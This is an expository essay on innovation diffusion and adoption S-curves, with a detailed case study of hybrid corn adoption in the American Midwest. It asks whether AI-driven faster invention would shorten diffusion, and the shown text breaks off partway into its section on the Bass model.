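# Innovation diffusion and adoption curves as limits on how fast society can absorb new technology

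## How new technologies spread, and what could limit the pace

The diffusion of innovations is the spread of new technologies and practices through a population over time. Sociologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied it since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly by counting adopters, such as farmers in a county who plant a new seed, households that own a television, or countries that run a telephone network. Adoption is the decision of one person, household or organisation to take up the technology, and diffusion is the combined result of many such decisions. The adoption curve shows the share of a population that has adopted a technology over time. It usually forms a stretched S, staying low for some years, climbing steeply, and flattening as it nears an upper limit.

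The best-known book on the subject is *Diffusion of Innovations*, which Everett Rogers, an American professor of rural sociology, published in 1962 after reviewing more than 500 earlier studies. In the opening chapter, *Elements of Diffusion*, Rogers writes that it is hard to get people to adopt a new idea even when its advantages are obvious, and that many years often pass between when it becomes available and when most people use it. The first example is a Peruvian village, Los Molinos, where a two-year campaign tried to persuade residents to boil their drinking water. The villagers knew of no link between sanitation and illness, and they thought boiled water was for the sick. The campaign largely failed, even though it required no new invention.

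Cases like Los Molinos support the general claim that, even if invention is quick, society changes only as fast as people and organisations adopt new technology. This claim matters more as invention gets faster. If AI systems came to do most research, design and engineering (automated development, for short), a new machine or medicine might go from idea to working product in weeks, but if the claim is right, it would still take years to spread, as Rogers described. Hardly anyone disputes the modest version of the claim, that adoption takes time. The bolder version is that adoption takes a roughly fixed time, so that past a certain point faster invention gains nothing. There is plenty of evidence for the modest version, and people often quote it in support of the bolder one.

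*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in dividing the path of a new technology into three stages. Invention is the first demonstration that something works. Innovation, in this narrower sense, turns it into a product that people can buy and use. Diffusion is the spread of that product among its users. In the case of solar power, Bell Labs invented a silicon solar cell in 1954, and panels that homeowners could order came later. Diffusion is far from over, since most of the world's electricity still comes from other sources. Automated development would act directly on invention and innovation. Whether it would also shorten diffusion depends on what takes up the time in that stage.

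Several things could limit how fast a new technology spreads. People have to hear of it and believe what they hear, and much of that belief comes from peer influence, the effect of existing adopters on people who have not yet adopted. They also have to expect a gain that is worth the price. Financing can be a limit too, since buyers may need credit and makers need money to develop and supply the technology. There must also be market buy-in, meaning that whoever must pay for, approve or use the technology is willing to do so, and in a hospital or a large firm that can involve many people at once. Finally, a technology needs complementary changes, such as new skills, layouts, procedures, rules and equipment, before it delivers its benefits. Fink and colleagues give the example of the motor car, which needed roads, petrol stations and repair services as well as factories.

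### The S-curve in numbers

Economists usually describe the adoption curve with the logistic formula:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^-(a+bt))

Here P(t) is the share of the population that has adopted by time t, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The other three letters vary from one adoption curve to another. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The speed is b, and a larger b makes the rise steeper. Changing a shifts the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. A logistic curve never quite reaches zero, so anyone who wants a starting date has to pick a threshold, such as the time when adoption reaches a tenth of the ceiling.

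How long does the steep part last? Let f be the share of the ceiling already reached, P/K. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(f / (1 − f)) = a + bt

On a logistic adoption curve, the natural logarithm of the ratio of adoption so far to adoption still to come rises by b every year. It is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.197, when adoption is at 10% of its ceiling, and ln(0.9/0.1), or +2.197, at 90%. Going from 10% to 90% is a rise of 4.39, which takes 4.39/b years regardless of the ceiling or when adoption began.

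A hypothetical household appliance has a ceiling of 80% of households, a = −4 and b = 0.4, with t in years from launch. It reaches 10% of its ceiling, or 8% of households, after about four and a half years. Adoption is fastest in year 10, when the appliance reaches half its ceiling, or 40% of households, and is gaining 8 percentage points a year. It reaches 90% of its ceiling, or 72% of households, after about fifteen and a half years. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39/0.4, or about 11 years. Doubling b cuts this to five and a half years. Changing a from −4 to −8 delays the halfway point from year 10 to year 20, but the climb still takes 11 years. A technology can therefore take off late and still spread quickly, and getting a product into shops sooner may not make it spread faster.

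The formula describes the curve but doesn't explain its shape. Fink and colleagues sort the explanations into two families. In one, adopters affect each other. The simplest of these models borrow from epidemics: people learn from those who already use the technology, so adoption is slow while there are few users to learn from and slows again when few non-users remain. In the other family, which economists call rank or probit models, adopters need not influence each other. They differ in size, skill or wealth, and each adopts once the technology is good or cheap enough for them. If most potential adopters are near the middle of the range and the price falls steadily, the share who adopt also follows an S-curve.

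The limits on the pace of adoption depend on which model applies. In an epidemic model, adoption speeds up when information spreads faster. In a rank model, it speeds up when the product improves or its price falls, which automated development might bring about. A good fit to a logistic curve does not show which model applies.

### Who adopts when, and what they look for

Rogers divided adopters into five categories by when they adopt. The scheme assumes that adoption times follow a bell curve and sets the boundaries between categories at fixed numbers of standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the mean. The last column below shows these boundaries for the imaginary appliance, which has a mean adoption time of 10 years and a standard deviation of about 4.5 years.

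| Category | Share of adopters | Time of adoption | The appliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | more than two standard deviations before the mean | before year 1 |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | between two and one before | years 1 to 5.5 |
| Early majority | 34% | from one before up to the mean | years 5.5 to 10 |
| Late majority | 34% | from the mean to one after | years 10 to 14.5 |
| Laggards | 16% | more than one after | after year 14.5 |

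The percentages are shares of those who eventually adopt. The 20% of households that never buy the appliance belong to no category.

These categories are slices of a continuum, though marketers, who have long used the names, often speak of early adopters as a distinct type of person. A household that buys a week before the year-5.5 boundary need not differ from one that buys a week after. Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, objected that many products do not follow a bell curve, and that Rogers gave no reason why innovators should be the first 2.5% for every product, or laggards the last 16%. They did see some justification for the cuts one standard deviation either side of the mean, because a bell curve switches between bending upwards and bending downwards at those points. They proposed finding the equivalent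 points on whatever curve a product follows, using the Bass model, which separates peer influence from outside influences such as advertising. On the appliance's logistic curve, that method puts 21% of adopters ahead of the early majority, compared with 16% under Rogers's cuts.

The categories can also be assigned only in hindsight, because calculating the mean and standard deviation requires the adoption times of nearly everyone who will ever adopt. A manufacturer that has sold to 5% of households by year 3 cannot know whether these buyers are the innovators and early adopters of a product that will reach 80%, or almost the whole market for one that will stop at 6%. The scheme does not measure speed either, since laggards are 16% of adopters whether the spread takes three years or sixty.

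Rogers names five attributes that help explain why some innovations spread faster than others, each as potential adopters perceive it. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation is than what it replaces, counting cost, effort and prestige. Compatibility is its fit with people's values, habits and existing equipment. Complexity is how hard it is to understand and use, and it slows adoption, while the other four attributes speed it. Trialability is how cheaply people can test the innovation before committing to it, and observability is how easily they can see it working for others. In Los Molinos, boiling water conflicted with villagers' beliefs about sickness, and its benefit was very hard to observe because it was the absence of illness.

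*The Illusion of Acceleration*, a 2024 essay on the blog Reaction Wheel, gives some American examples. Households adopted refrigerators faster than stand-alone freezers because a refrigerator is more useful to most people. They also adopted mobile phones faster than the first landlines, even though getting a mobile is a smaller improvement for someone with a landline than getting a landline was for someone with no phone. The essay attributes this to compatibility, since new mobile owners could call every telephone already in service, while early landline owners had few people to call. Rogers held that the five attributes explain between 49% and 87% of the differences in the rate of adoption. The essay traces that figure to an earlier edition of Rogers's own book and reports no independent confirmation. The list is probably best used as a sensible set of questions to ask about a product, without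 the percentages.

All five attributes depend at least partly on the product. Designers can make a product cheaper, simpler and easier to try, so faster and better design might shorten diffusion as well as the stages before it. This is the main objection to the idea that adoption takes a fixed time. Designers have less control over the other influences on Rogers's list. Adoption is fastest when an authority orders it, as with seat belts, and slowest when many people have to agree. It also depends on the channels through which news travels and the effort put into promotion.

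### How long technologies have taken to arrive

The most thorough evidence on how long technologies take to spread comes from the economist Diego Comin and several co-authors. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention.

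Comin and Hobijn rarely had a record of when a technology reached a country, so they inferred the date from later figures for its use, such as shipping tonnage or the number of computers. Use climbs steeply just after a technology arrives and more gently as the years pass, so a country whose curve is still steep when others have flattened must have started later. In their 2008 draft, the average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years and the median was 35. The first American steamboat patent, for example, dates from 1788. The curves imply that the United States adopted steam and motor merchant ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Comin and Hobijn kept 836 of 1,278 pairs of country and technology, and dropped most of the rest because the curve implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented.

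These lags are measured from invention, so they combine the time it took to develop a usable product with the time that product took to spread. The choice of starting date can matter a lot. Fink and colleagues, who extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, which gives a lag of 37 years. They date solar power from the 1954 Bell Labs cell, which gives 56. Much of that time was spent developing cars and panels that were worth buying, and automated development might have saved some of it. The gaps between countries are better evidence about diffusion. Nigeria was 146 years behind the United States in steam and motor shipping, and the lack of a working ship cannot explain that delay.

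The lags also varied far more with the technology than with the country. In the 2008 draft, differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%, with most of the rest shared between the two or unexplained. If each society absorbed new technology at its own fixed speed, one would expect the country to matter more than the technology.

A country can have a technology for decades and use very little of it, which a count of adopters doesn't show. A household with a single light bulb counts as an adopter of electricity, as does one that uses it for heating, washing and cooking. Researchers call this difference in depth of use the intensive margin. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic curve stops fitting once measurements include it. Kilowatt-hours have no natural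 ceiling, unlike the share of households with electricity, which cannot exceed 100%.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured the lag and the depth separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 42 years. After allowing for income, the average country used a technology 47% as intensively as a group of 17 rich countries that they call Western, Japan among them. A few of the technologies:

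| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, years | Depth of use in the average country, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Adoption lags shortened everywhere over the two centuries. For each year later that a technology was invented, its lag was about 1.1% shorter in non-Western countries and 0.8% shorter in Western ones, so poorer countries were catching up on when technologies arrived. But they fell further behind on how intensively they used them, by about 0.5% a year. This second trend is rougher, since it accounts for only 11% of the variation among non-Western countries, and the gaps are widest for harvesters, cars and tractors, all invented around 1900, not for the newest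 technologies. Still, it has large consequences if it is right. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a growth model, the income gap between Western and other countries widened by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, compared with an actual factor of 3.9. They attribute much of the nineteenth-century widening to late arrival and the twentieth-century widening to shallow use.

Fink and colleagues report that the depth gap has begun to close for technologies invented after 1990, and they estimate that developing countries use 4G mobile networks 35% more intensively than advanced ones. This finding rests on three technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G, each measured by the number of people who live within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. The result is good evidence that operators built networks quickly in poor countries, but little evidence of how much people there use them.

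### Whether adoption is getting faster

Many people believe that each new technology spreads faster than the last. The evidence for this is fairly strong when it comes to how soon technologies reach countries. In Comin and Hobijn's sample, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country was 4.3 years shorter for every decade later the technology was invented. The rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so the trend began well before computers or post-war globalisation. It must eventually slow, because at that rate a 45-year lag would disappear in little more than a century.

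The popular version of the claim that adoption is speeding up rests on a chart of American households. W. Michael Cox and Richard Alm of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published it in the *New York Times* in 2008, with one line for each product, and the lines for recent products look steeper than the old ones. The *Harvard Business Review* later ran a redrawn version under a headline about adoption speeding up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted trend lines to a chart of this kind in *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025). The fitted time for a technology to reach 70% of US households falls from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000, but the time to reach 10% shows no such fall. On these figures, products took about as long as ever to reach a tenth of households, then spread from there to 70% much faster.

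The fit includes only technologies that reached 70% adoption. Epoch AI acknowledges this selection bias and judges that it does not substantially change the conclusion. But there is reason to think the bias is a bigger problem, because the household figures stop in 2005. A product launched in 1985 could be included only if it reached 70% within 20 years, while a product launched in 1900 had about a century. This excludes recent products that spread slowly, which biases the trend towards acceleration. The country estimates have the same problem for the newest technologies, since data that end in 2003 cannot show a 40-year lag for the internet. The cut-off has much less effect on the trend among technologies invented before 1950.

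Reaction Wheel has a different complaint, that the chart compares unlike products. A mobile phone is a small step for a household that already has a telephone, a bank account and an electricity supply, and a landline in 1900 was a much larger one. Its more direct evidence is a product that breaks the pattern. The personal computer came decades after radio and television and spread through American households more slowly than either:

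| Product | From 10% to 25% of US households | From 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 6 years | 6 years |
| Television | 4 years | 5 years |
| Personal computer | 9 years | 15 years |

A radio or television was easy to enjoy on the first evening, but a computer in 1981 was intimidating and had no clear use for a family.

Reaction Wheel argues instead that adoption speeds up and slows down in waves. The first products of a new family, such as electric lighting, spread slowly because power stations, wires, agreed standards and the habit of using them are not yet in place. As people build and settle these things, later products in the family become more compatible with what already exists and spread fast. Then a new family starts, as with early computers, and adoption is slow again. The essay concedes that faster communication helped over the long run, but news already travels instantly and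 cannot travel any faster. Some of this account is fitted to a few examples, and a believer in acceleration could reply that computing's slow start was still quicker than electricity's. One product cannot break a trend, but the objection to the chart stands either way, because a trend drawn through landlines, radios and mobile phones does not show how quickly households will take up something unfamiliar.

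The speed of adoption is also a poor guide to a technology's importance. General Electric sold millions of electric carving knives in the 1960s, and about seven years after their invention in 1964, a third of American households owned one. Electric blenders took roughly three times as long to reach that share, but many more households today have a blender than an electric carving knife.

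## Hybrid corn in the American Midwest: information, profit and local supply

Hybrid corn is the standard example of an adoption curve in economics. American farmers began to buy the seed in the 1920s, and nearly every corn grower in Iowa was planting it by the early 1940s. Farmers could try a little of it with the equipment they already had, so the delay in its spread had little to do with machines or buildings. Sociologists who interviewed Iowa farmers in the 1940s looked for the cause in the farmers' characters and contacts. In the 1950s, an economist studied the role of profits across most of the country and found that much of the delay came before farmers could buy suitable seed, because breeders had to develop it separately for each region.

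### Seed that lasted one season

Wind carries pollen from the tassel of one corn plant to the silks of its neighbours, so each kernel on an ear can have a different male parent. Corn that reproduces this way is called open-pollinated. Before the 1930s, farmers picked the best ears at harvest and planted the kernels the next spring. This seed cost them very little, and generations of selection had fitted it to local soils and climates.

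Corn that fertilises itself for several generations becomes stunted. In 1908 George Shull and Edward East separately reported that crossing two such inbred lines gave plants that outperformed ordinary corn. But the seed for these plants had to grow on the stunted inbred parents, which bore so few kernels that the seed was too expensive to sell. Donald Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, solved the problem in 1918 by crossing twice. A breeder crosses line A with line B and line C with line D, then crosses the two vigorous offspring. Farmers buy the seed from this second cross, which grows on plants that bear full ears.

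The yield gain from hybrid corn lasts for only one crop, because plants grown from saved hybrid kernels are partly inbred again and yield much less. Farmers who switched to hybrids therefore had to buy seed every spring. Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption*, adds that the switch made their skill in choosing seed ears useless, and many were proud of that skill. Seed companies gained customers who came back each year and could not copy the product.

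### Interviews in two Iowa communities

In 1942 the Iowa Agricultural Experiment Station paid for a study of how hybrid corn had spread. Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, designed the survey and sent a research assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers around Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. The farmers had to remember when they first heard of hybrid seed, when they first planted it and who influenced them, and some had to think back ten years or more.

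Hybrid corn seed left the experimental stage around 1927 and was in almost universal use among Iowa farmers a little over ten years later, a success that Ryan and Gross called remarkable in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* (1950). Yet some farmers used it at least ten years before others. Lack of news does not explain most of that gap, because farmers took an average of seven years to adopt hybrid seed after first hearing of it, according to *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, a 1955 report from Iowa State's extension service.

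Most farmers in the interviews had first heard of the seed from a salesman, but it was mainly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it. They also wanted to test it themselves, and almost none planted their whole crop with hybrids the first time. A typical farmer began with a small part of the corn acreage and added more over the following years. Only those who started very late planted a large share the first time. The share of farmers who had tried hybrids was therefore always higher than the share of acres planted with them, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

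Younger and better-educated farmers adopted sooner. Ryan and Gross described early adopters as flexible and calculating, and late adopters as bound by tradition. They wrote that anyone who refused even a trial until after 1937 or 1938 was "conservative beyond all demands of reasonable business methods".

The farmers in the study lived in two communities in the same county and had much the same weather, prices and choice of seed. The study was therefore well suited to finding out which farmers adopt hybrid corn first, but it could not explain why Iowa adopted it years before Alabama.

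### When the seed arrived and how fast farmers took it up

Zvi Griliches, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, took on that second problem in *Hybrid Corn* (1957). He used official estimates of the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed each year in 31 states and 132 crop reporting districts, which are groups of neighbouring counties, usually nine to a state. For each area he plotted the percentages on special graph paper that turns a logistic curve into a straight line, and tried different ceilings until the points lined up. A standard regression then gave the slope and the start, which he defined as the year in which the area reached 10% of its ceiling.

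The table gives the results for eight of the states. The fourth column is 4.39 divided by the speed, b.

| State | Start | Speed (b) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling, share of corn acreage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Illinois | 1936 | 0.79 | 5.6 | 100% |
| Ohio | 1937 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 100% |
| Nebraska | 1939 | 0.62 | 7.1 | 97% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 94% |
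| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

The curves fit very closely, which may partly reflect how the data were compiled. The statisticians compiled the percentages from postal questionnaires with a poor response rate, and their instructions amounted to using a growth curve to adjust the data when in doubt. Griliches read the department's correspondence and concluded that this had not mattered much, because the figures still varied erratically from year to year and place to place. He used the logistic only as a convenient summary and did not offer it as a theory of how farmers behave.

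Griliches separated two delays that a single adoption curve combines. The supply lag is the time before anyone sells suitable seed in an area, and the acceptance lag is the time farmers there take to adopt it once they can buy it. A hybrid bred for Iowa did not suit Georgia, where the growing season, insects and diseases were different, so breeders had to apply Jones's method of making better corn place by place. Season length depends mostly on latitude, so varieties moved east and west more easily than north and south. No satisfactory hybrids were on sale in much of the South until the mid-1940s, and Griliches thought it senseless to call southern farmers slow without taking this delay into account.

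Griliches checked whether the 10% date measured supply by comparing it with the first year in which hybrids clearly beat the old varieties in each area's field trials. The areas fell in nearly the same order on both dates, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and seed was on sale in quantity about two years after hybrids won the trials.

Companies went first to the places where they expected to sell most. Jones worked in Connecticut, and hybrid seed was on sale there by 1920, but the business took off in the Corn Belt, the states around Iowa and Illinois where corn covered the most land. Salesmen who visited individual farms sold almost 90% of the seed there. Southern corn plots were too small to pay for such visits, so farmers had to go to a store. Districts where corn took up more of the farmland started earlier, with a correlation of −0.55 between corn density and starting date. The correlation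 strengthened to −0.82 when Griliches grouped districts by starting year, but averaging removes much of the local variation, so the weaker correlation is the fairer test. The effect of density is also hard to separate from that of being close to a district that already had seed.

Public research explains several of the exceptions. Wisconsin and Minnesota started early because their experiment stations did far more breeding than their corn acreage justified, and one district of Florida was ahead of its neighbours because of one scientist, F. H. Hull. Policy could also lengthen the lag, as when some stations kept their inbred lines for favoured local growers, or when authorities in some areas kept out large seed companies to protect small local ones.

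Griliches used farmers' profit to explain why adoption was faster in some states than in others. Hybrids seemed to raise yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre where yields were already high. A gain of 15% is 6 bushels on an acre that yields 40, and just over 2 on an acre that yields 15. A farm's total gain also depended on its corn acreage. The average yield before hybrids and the corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the differences in speed between states.

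Griliches argued that hybrid corn spread faster where it was more profitable, even though it was worth buying in both places, because farmers notice a large advantage sooner. Weather, soil and luck make yields vary widely between fields and years, so a farmer needs repeated comparisons to be sure that one seed is better. As a statistical rule of thumb, the number of comparisons needed rises with the square of the variation and falls with the square of the gap between the seeds. A 7% advantage would therefore take about eight times as many comparisons to establish as a 20% one. Farmers got only one harvest a year, which is one reason it was worth watching a neighbour's field for more comparisons.

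The weak point in Griliches's analysis is how he measured the hybrids' advantage. He had three sets of figures on how much better hybrids yielded, from a government farm programme, a postal survey and the experiment stations, but they were unrelated where they overlapped. He used the pre-hybrid yield as a stand-in, which works well only if hybrids beat the old corn by the same percentage everywhere from the start.

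### Why the country was slower than Iowa

Sutch reports that hybrids covered 0.7% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1933 and 99.5% in 1943. With a ceiling of 100%, the natural logarithm of the ratio of hybrid to other acreage rose from −4.96 to 5.29 over those ten years. Its average yearly increase, b, was therefore about 1.0, which matches Griliches's estimate from the years in between. Iowa's farmers took a little over four years to go from 10% to 90% hybrid acreage.

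Hybrid seed's share of US corn acreage rose from about 0.1% in 1933 to about 70% in 1946. The log-odds of that share rose by 7.75 in thirteen years, so the logistic growth rate, b, was about 0.6 a year. At that rate, the share would take 7.4 years to climb from 10% to 90% and would have reached 96.3% in 1950. The country reached 96.3% in 1960, and the implied growth rate between 1946 and 1960 was only 0.17 a year.

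The curve also fits poorly in the middle. A logistic that passes through the 1933 and 1946 figures gives 6% in 1940, but a *New York Times* headline in September of that year said half of the corn crop was hybrid. That figure may be a share of bushels, which would overstate adoption because hybrids reached the best land first, but this can't account for so large a gap. If the country passed 10% before 1940 and reached 90% in about 1954, as the later figures imply, the rise took at least fourteen years, not seven.

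The reason is that the national figure combines places that started at different times. If a country grew half its corn in Iowa and half in Georgia, and each state followed the curve that Griliches fitted, the national share would be about 50% in 1943, when Iowa had finished and Georgia had hardly begun. Five years later it would still be only 54%. Adoption in Georgia would then speed up, and the total would approach its ceiling of 90% in the late 1950s. Iowa takes 4.3 years to get from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, Georgia takes 8.8, and the two together take more than 18. The same thing happens within a single state. Districts in central Illinois had speeds of nearly 1.2, while those in the far south started about four years later and moved more slowly, and the speed for the whole state was 0.79.

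By 1946 most of the corn land not yet converted to hybrids was in places where adoption had started late, was rising slowly or would level off at a low share. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reported that in 1959 hybrid use in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota had levelled off at between 30% and 60% of corn land. Yields there were so low and erratic that the seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated fields. In the South, hybrid use was still rising towards an expected 70% or 80%. These ceilings later rose. R. Dixon, who re-examined the figures in 1980 with more years of data, treated the ceiling as close to 100% almost everywhere. Griliches had allowed for this, since better hybrids or a better market for corn would make the seed profitable on more farms.

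Where good seed was on sale and the gain was large, American farmers took about four years to adopt hybrid corn. The national adoption curve spans well over a decade, but much of the difference is time that breeders and seed companies took to develop seed worth adopting. Automated development might shorten that kind of research.

### What the sociologists and the economist disagreed about

Griliches thought that sociologists had been studying a different question. Personality, education and social standing might well determine which farmers in a community adopt first, but their averages differ too little between regions to explain why hybrids spread faster in some than in others. Adding an index of living standards to the regressions did not help. Griliches conceded that the two kinds of explanation were hard to separate, because good corn land, large farms, schooling and income tended to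 occur together. Where hybrids spread slowly, it is hard to say whether the cause was poor corn or poor farmers. The western edge of the Corn Belt was one of the few places that had poor corn but farmers who were not especially poor, and adoption there was slow.

Everett Rogers, whose categories of adopters grew out of this tradition of rural research, observed that Griliches had left out learning from other farmers. The economist Paul David, in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003), points out that the 1957 study neither explained why farmers did not all adopt at once nor modeled how an individual farmer decides. Edwin Mansfield offered an explanation in 1961 with an epidemic model. If people meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the share who have adopted. If a fixed fraction of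 those meetings convert the non-user, adoption follows a logistic curve. But people do not meet at random, and a rank model also produces an S-curve.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Iowa's farmers listened to their neighbours because the neighbours had evidence, and the evidence was clearer where the gain was larger. The accounts disagree mainly about the farmers who waited. Ryan and Gross thought them unreasonable, whereas Griliches thought that farmers generally acted to make money, and predicted that wherever they seemed not to, closer study would show that the change had been less profitable than it appeared.

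### Whether the seed was worth buying before 1937

Sutch studied Iowa and concluded that hybrids had no clear economic advantage when farmers planted their corn in 1936. Griliches took his figure of a 15% to 20% yield gain from publications of 1940 and later. In the Iowa corn yield tests, volunteer farmers across the state grew hybrids and open-pollinated corn side by side. Hybrids yielded an average of 9.3% more from 1926 to 1933, but only 7% more in the district that adopted them first.

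Gains of that size added less than 4 bushels an acre on an average Iowa farm, and perhaps as many as 6 on a very good one. During the Depression, hybrid seed cost about $6 a bushel and a bushel planted three acres, so the seed cost $2 an acre. Corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in 1931 and 1932, so a farmer needed more than 6 extra bushels an acre to pay for the seed.

This result is sensitive to its assumptions. Sutch's earlier version assumed that a bushel of seed planted two acres, and required 9 extra bushels. Neither version subtracts the cost of the seed that the hybrid replaced, which averaged $1.59 a bushel in 1932 for farmers who bought it. Subtracting that lowers the requirement to 4.6 bushels, within reach of a very good farm but not an average one. A higher corn price would lower it further, and 32 cents was extremely low. But more expensive seed would raise it, and by 1935 Pioneer,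 the largest producer of hybrid seed, was charging an average of $9.54 a bushel. Hybrids seem to have been a doubtful purchase for an ordinary farmer in the early 1930s and a much better one for a farmer with good land.

Sutch attributes farmers' purchases of hybrid corn to salesmanship. Henry A. Wallace, who founded the seed company Pioneer, edited the leading farm magazine in the Midwest and used it to promote hybrids. Pioneer picked one farmer on each lane and supplied free seed for half of his corn acreage, in return for half of any extra crop the hybrids produced. The farmer ran little risk, and his neighbours could watch the result. Wallace became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933 and kept a financial interest in the company. The department's 1936 yearbook, which went out to farmers across the country, had a headline about yield gains of up to 35%.

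The free-seed offer supports Griliches's case as well as Sutch's, because hybrids could be a poor bargain at the list price but a good one for farmers who accepted the offer.

### Drought, and the sales that paid for better seed

In the droughts of 1934 and 1936, between 30% and 40% of Iowa's corn acreage was not worth harvesting. The 1936 yield tests showed hybrids ahead by as much as 54% in one district. Demand jumped, and the hybrid share of corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points in Iowa and 22 in Illinois in a single year. Sutch argues that the 1936 drought was decisive because it revealed an advantage farmers had not known about.

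In Sutch's own regressions, the drought has a rather modest effect. They compare 44 Corn Belt districts by the year in which hybrids reached 40% of the acreage. A district that lost 50 percentage points more of its normal yield in 1936 reached that level about nine months sooner. A district whose normal yield was 10 bushels higher reached it about two and a half years sooner, and normal yield is Griliches's explanation for the differences in adoption. The leading district had reached 40% in the spring of 1936, before that summer's drought. In Ohio, which the drought largely missed, the hybrid share still rose 18 percentage points the following year.

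*Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress* (Meyers and Rhode, 2021) draws on Griliches's own papers, which contain far more detailed records than anyone had published. The Iowa trials confirm that hybrids did better than the old corn in extreme drought. In the other data, which cover more states but start only in 1937, the hybrid advantage was no larger in dry conditions. Hybrids yielded more in most kinds of weather, by about 6 bushels an acre on farms that grew both. That supports Griliches's assumption of a general gain, at least for the years after Iowa's farmers had switched.

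The effect of drought on adoption is less clear. Meyers and Rhode (2019), in *Exploring the Causes Driving Hybrid Corn Adoption from 1933 to 1955*, found that a drought lowered the odds of an acre being planted with hybrids the next year by about 14%, while each additional year of drought since 1931 raised them by about 21%. When they counted only the previous five years, more drought went with less adoption. Dry years left farmers short of money but also made them want hardier corn, and both effects may be at work. The 1934 drought sped up adoption more than the 1936 drought did. Most districts had almost no hybrids in 1934, so seeing the new corn outlast the old in local fields cannot have persuaded their farmers.

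Drought also made hybrid seed scarce, because seed is itself a crop. Pioneer's seed harvest fell from 31.4 bushels per acre in the 1933–34 season to 15.9 in the next. The Funk Brothers company more than doubled its prices for both hybrid and open-pollinated seed between 1933 and 1937, which suggests a general shortage as well as growing demand for hybrids. Pioneer responded by moving part of its breeding to Argentina, where the seasons are reversed. This gave it two generations of corn a year instead of one, though farmers still had only one harvest a year to judge the seed by.

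Sutch also argues that seed sales paid for research that improved the corn. Pioneer had lost money in 1927 and again in 1932, according to Living History Farm's *The Science Of Hybrids*. Its income from seed then nearly quadrupled, from 16,525 bushels sold at an average of $6.58 in 1933 to 40,586 bushels at $9.96 for the 1937 crop. Pioneer and its main rivals spent heavily on research, and the new varieties stood up better in the wind, tolerated closer planting and made better use of fertiliser. In 1989 and 1990, Pioneer's researchers planted 41 of the company's old varieties, released from 1934 to 1989, in neighbouring fields. Yields rose by about 1.16 bushels an acre for each year later that a variety was released. The gain on farms was larger, but it also depended on nitrogen fertiliser and on tractors, which did away with the wide rows that horses needed.

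Early adopters' seed purchases paid for development, which then made the seed worth adopting for farmers who had held back. This cycle probably needed outside help to start. Public breeders had supplied many of the early inbred lines, and private firms might have failed in the 1920s without them.

Sutch's evidence most strongly undermines the assumption that hybrids were plainly superior from the start. Griliches treated diffusion as a move from one settled state to another, slowed by imperfect knowledge, but hybrids kept improving because farmers were adopting them. His explanation of why some regions adopted faster than others holds up much better. Griliches left out every observation below 5% of an area's ceiling, and Iowa had only reached 6% in 1935, so his fitted curves exclude most of the disputed years.

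Ryan and Gross believed that hybrid corn was already profitable in the early 1930s, so the farmers who waited seemed unreasonable to them. If the seed did not become profitable on an average Iowa farm until about 1937, many of those farmers had waited until it was profitable.

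## Colour television and the Bass model: predicting adoption from peer influence

Iowa farmers usually heard of hybrid corn from a salesman and bought it on a neighbour's recommendation. The logistic curves that Griliches fitted describe the speed of adoption with a single number, so they cannot separate these two influences. In 1969 Frank Bass, an American marketing professor, published a model with a number for each. Manufacturers could use it to forecast how many units of a new product they would sell and when sales would peak, and it became one of the most widely used models in marketing.

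### The chance of buying now

The model covers products that a household buys once and keeps for years, such as a refrigerator, and it counts only first purchases. Suppose that m households will eventually buy, and that F is the share of them that already have. For a household that has not yet bought, the chance of buying now, as a yearly rate, is

p + qF

In the Bass model, p is outside influence, such as advertising and sales visits, and stays constant over time. Peer influence is q, and its effect grows with the number of existing buyers. Bass called people who respond to outside influence "innovators" and people who respond to peer influence "imitators". Rogers, by contrast, used "innovators" for the first 2.5% of adopters.

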